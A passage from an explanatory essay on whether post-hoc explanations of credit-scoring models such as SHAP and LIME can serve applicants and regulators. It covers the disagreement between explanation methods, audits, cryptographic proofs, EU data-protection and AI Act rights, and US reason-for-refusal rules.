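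Some researchers have had better results by making people compare alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial with 16 clinicians in which showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and another with ten in which showing arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and brought trust closer to the model's reliability. Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's. The loan officer could do the same with little extra effort, then take a second look at any application where the two judgments differ.

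## Explanations supplied by an interested party, and the legal right to one

A loan officer and the team that built the lender's model both want to find the model's mistakes, but a refused applicant and the lender may want different things. If the applicant suspects discrimination, the lender, which computes the explanation, is safer with one that gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations can't do what the law wants from them in such a situation. They contrast it with cooperative settings such as debugging and scientific research, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. Their argument has four premises:

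1. The provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposed interests.
2. Many different explanations of the same decision are defensible.
3. The provider chooses among them.
4. The recipient can't check the choice.

If all four hold, the applicant can't rely on the explanation to contest the decision or to do better next time.

The first premise holds to varying degrees. A lender loses money by refusing good customers, and one with a sound model may have nothing to hide. But an applicant can't tell an honest lender from a dishonest one by reading a single letter. Bordt and colleagues point out that people learn to trust a human expert's explanations over many exchanges, and an applicant usually gets only one.

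The second premise rests on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Researchers can rule out absurd explanations, such as those that ignore the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual in a standard German credit dataset.

The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. A lender that fears a complaint about age discrimination would presumably prefer the comparison with young applicants, in which age counts for −0.08, to the one in which it counts for −0.6. It could also choose age bins that lower age in the ranking. Researchers have gone further and designed models and reference samples so that LIME or SHAP hid a model's reliance on a protected attribute. Bordt and colleagues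 think the ordinary choices already give a provider enough freedom to influence the explanation without such manipulation.

Even an examiner with the source code and training data can only test whether an explanation is consistent with the model. The examiner can't prove that the lender should have used another method or trained another model. The explanation itself may reveal very little. On breast tumour data, SHAP charts for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from charts for the same classifier trained on random labels.

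### How often defensible methods disagree

The best evidence for the second premise comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers weren't comparable across methods, so they looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

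The researchers defined measures of these differences. Suppose one method's top three features, in order, are income (−), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), income (−) and postcode (−). Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 0.67. Sign agreement is also 0.67, because both shared features have the same sign in each list. Rank agreement is 0, because no feature has the same position in both lists.

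They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. Some of the results were:

| Data and model | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven facts about criminal defendants, neural network | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| Words in news articles, neural network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Regions of photographs, ResNet-18 | LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
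| Pixels of photographs, ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

A negative correlation means that features near the top of one list tend to be near the bottom of the other. The figure for news articles overstates the disagreement, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every later word down a place and can reduce rank agreement to zero.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The second pair multiplies gradients by the input or by its distance from a baseline, and the first doesn't. This difference helps justify the methods' disagreement, but it doesn't help the applicant, because the argument requires only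 that each explanation be defensible.

Practitioners also had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When practitioners choose this way, it would be hard to fault a lender for picking whichever method suited it.

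*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. That might spare engineers some confusion, but it wouldn't protect an applicant from an interested provider, because the provider would control the setting and two methods can agree on a misleading explanation.

### Giving the choice to an auditor

The most direct countermeasure is for an auditor to choose the method, its settings and the reference data, and to announce them before seeing any results. The lender then chooses only the model. Announcing the choices in advance also protects the lender, because the auditor can't search for the most damaging explanation afterwards.

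An auditor needs access to the model. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to explain the systems it supervises and give access to them. The office can also appoint independent auditors and fine companies for misleading answers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Office supervises only systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems in very large online platforms. A bank's credit model would usually be a matter for national authorities, and several countries had still not appointed all of theirs in the summer of 2026.

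### Testing decisions without an attribution

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly, using reference data of the examiner's own choice. Take these invented figures for 1,000 applicants:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants who would repay | 240 | 400 |
| Approved | 210 | 320 |
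| Approved applicants who would repay | 180 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 42% | 64% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 75% | 75% |

The lender fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, but passes equal opportunity, which requires equal rates only among people who would repay. The lender can't change either result by switching to another explanation method.

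Someone still has to decide which test matters. Nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the second test depends on estimates. An individual applicant can't learn from either test why the lender refused them.

Explanations can still be useful when an examiner can query the model, although Bordt and colleagues say otherwise. The examiner needs a suspicion to test, and an attribution can supply one, for example by showing that the model relies heavily on years in employment. Bordt and colleagues' argument is a good reason for auditors to compute that attribution themselves.

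### Explanations from real cases only

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that needs only a record of past cases and the model's outputs. It learns a score for each feature value, so that adding up the scores of whichever features are known gives a good guess at the model's output:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)\quad\text{for every group of features }J$$

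Here $C(x)$ is the model's output, $f_j(x_j)$ is the score for the value of feature $j$, and $G$ is the guess when no feature is known. The function $F$ turns the sum into a probability if the model classifies cases and otherwise leaves it unchanged. During fitting, the software hides features at random so that the scores work for any group of features.

A consumer organisation could collect decisions from its members and run this method without the lender's help. Rawal and colleagues say the known attacks on other explainers don't work against it, because it never runs the model on invented people. But if the lender supplies the records, it could leave some out.

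The scores measure what a feature reveals about the decision, which may differ from what the model uses. In the earlier example, the model scores only home ownership, and in the data every owner has home insurance and nobody else does. If the software hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error, an insured owner gets 0.33 for ownership and 0.33 for insurance. An auditor who took the insurance score as proof that the lender's model uses insurance would be wrong.

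The same property can be an advantage in a discrimination audit. Because the method accepts features that the model never received, an auditor could check whether race predicts refusals even if the lender doesn't record race. If it does, the auditor would still need to investigate further, since race might predict refusals only because it is correlated with income.

### Cryptographic proof

An applicant may accept the lender's declared method but doubt that the lender followed it. The lender can settle this doubt with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret parts.

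The lender would first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the model and the background data without disclosing them. Each refusal letter would include a proof that the committed model produced the score from the applicant's data and that the declared method produced the attributions. The proof would fail if the lender used a different model for the explanation.

If the method samples at random, someone other than the lender has to supply the random seed, because otherwise the lender could repeat the sampling until it liked the result. The proof also can't show that the declared method was a good one, and a badly chosen background would pass. It would therefore work best after an auditor has approved the method and the data. Producing the proof also takes much more computation than producing the explanation.

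### What EU data protection law requires

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no general right to an explanation and that the EU's highest court would have to settle its meaning. A case about a phone contract has since settled much of it. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

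Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

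A court-appointed expert wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court didn't require this list. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Someone other than the lender can then compare the explanation with the facts, at least in disputed cases.

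The Court didn't consider SHAP or any similar method, so whether an attribution would be enough is open to argument. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude an explanation of a smoothed copy of the model, or one in which the software has binned the applicant's age only for the explanation. A marginal SHAP attribution computed exactly for the deployed model would be accurate, but it would give the applicant the result of a comparison rather than the account of the procedure they are entitled to.

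Intelligibility is another obstacle, because some specialists in data protection law found SHAP charts too difficult. An attribution also can't supply the Court's own example of a good explanation, because income can have an attribution of −1 whether a raise would help or hurt the applicant. A SHAP chart alone would therefore probably fall short. A letter would come much closer if it described in words how the applicant compares with the average and what the model would have decided with a higher income.

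### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, for decisions based on the output of systems listed as high-risk in its Annex III, including models that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer relies on a score. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the affected person may ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

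Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave this date in a consumer manual, and the amending Regulation didn't change it. But that Regulation postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, along with most duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then, so the new right has nothing to apply to yet. Systems already in use by that date will generally stay outside these rules unless their design changes significantly. It is uncertain how a court would combine these provisions.

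An attribution could supply part of the "main elements" if the score largely decided the case. It can't show the system's role, such as whether the officer could overrule the score and why they didn't. It also omits any information the officer considered but the model didn't receive. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants these explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). To do so, an applicant would need to know both the factors behind the model's score and the officer's reasons.

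### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law is older and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the minimum score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

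The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that the lender's pass mark is 4.5 and that those who just reach it are 35 years old and earn 55,000 on average. For the applicant aged 30 who earns 40,000, the two calculations give:

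| Comparison group | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.04 × (30 − 45) = −0.6 | 0.00002 × (40,000 − 50,000) = −0.2 |
| Applicants at the pass mark | 0.04 × (30 − 35) = −0.2 | 0.00002 × (40,000 − 55,000) = −0.3 |

Both rows are SHAP attributions with different background data. SHAP with one of these backgrounds therefore does what the commentary describes when the formula adds up separate points. Even with such a formula, the lender has some choice, because the main reason is age in the first row and income in the second, although a letter with room for four reasons would include both.

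The principal reasons for a decision are harder to identify when a model's features interact, because the model doesn't assign separate points to each factor. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, and SHAP is a natural extension, but there is no guidance on how to judge similarity for such models. The reasons must also be accurate, which limits the versions of SHAP a lender can use. Conditional SHAP could list a lack of home insurance as a reason even when the model doesn't use insurance as an input. With a small background sample, the principal reasons could change each time the lender runs the software.

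The US standard for intelligibility is easier to meet. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason. A correctly computed attribution could therefore satisfy the rule and still leave the applicant unsure what to change.

### Would a properly specified attribution be enough?

Some researchers think that attributions can meet legal requirements if the method suits the purpose. Rawal and colleagues say that their method meets specific requirements in leading AI regulations, though scores that credit an unused feature would be hard to reconcile with the US requirement to report factors actually scored. Sarpong and Commey's defence of attributions suggests a similar conclusion. If changing the baseline only changes the question being answered, a regulator could specify the question by prescribing the comparison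 group and the other details on Sarpong and Commey's checklist.

A rule that sets the comparison group is a good answer to much of Bordt and colleagues' argument. They are right that no choice is uniquely correct, but the rule doesn't need a uniquely correct group. If all lenders had to compare refused applicants with those at the pass mark, they could no longer pick the comparison that suited them, and an authority could repeat the calculation. The commentary to Regulation B already does some of this for simple scoring formulas.

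A specification wouldn't stop a lender from choosing whichever of several equally accurate models has the most convenient attributions. Finding out whether that model treats people fairly would still require testing its decisions.
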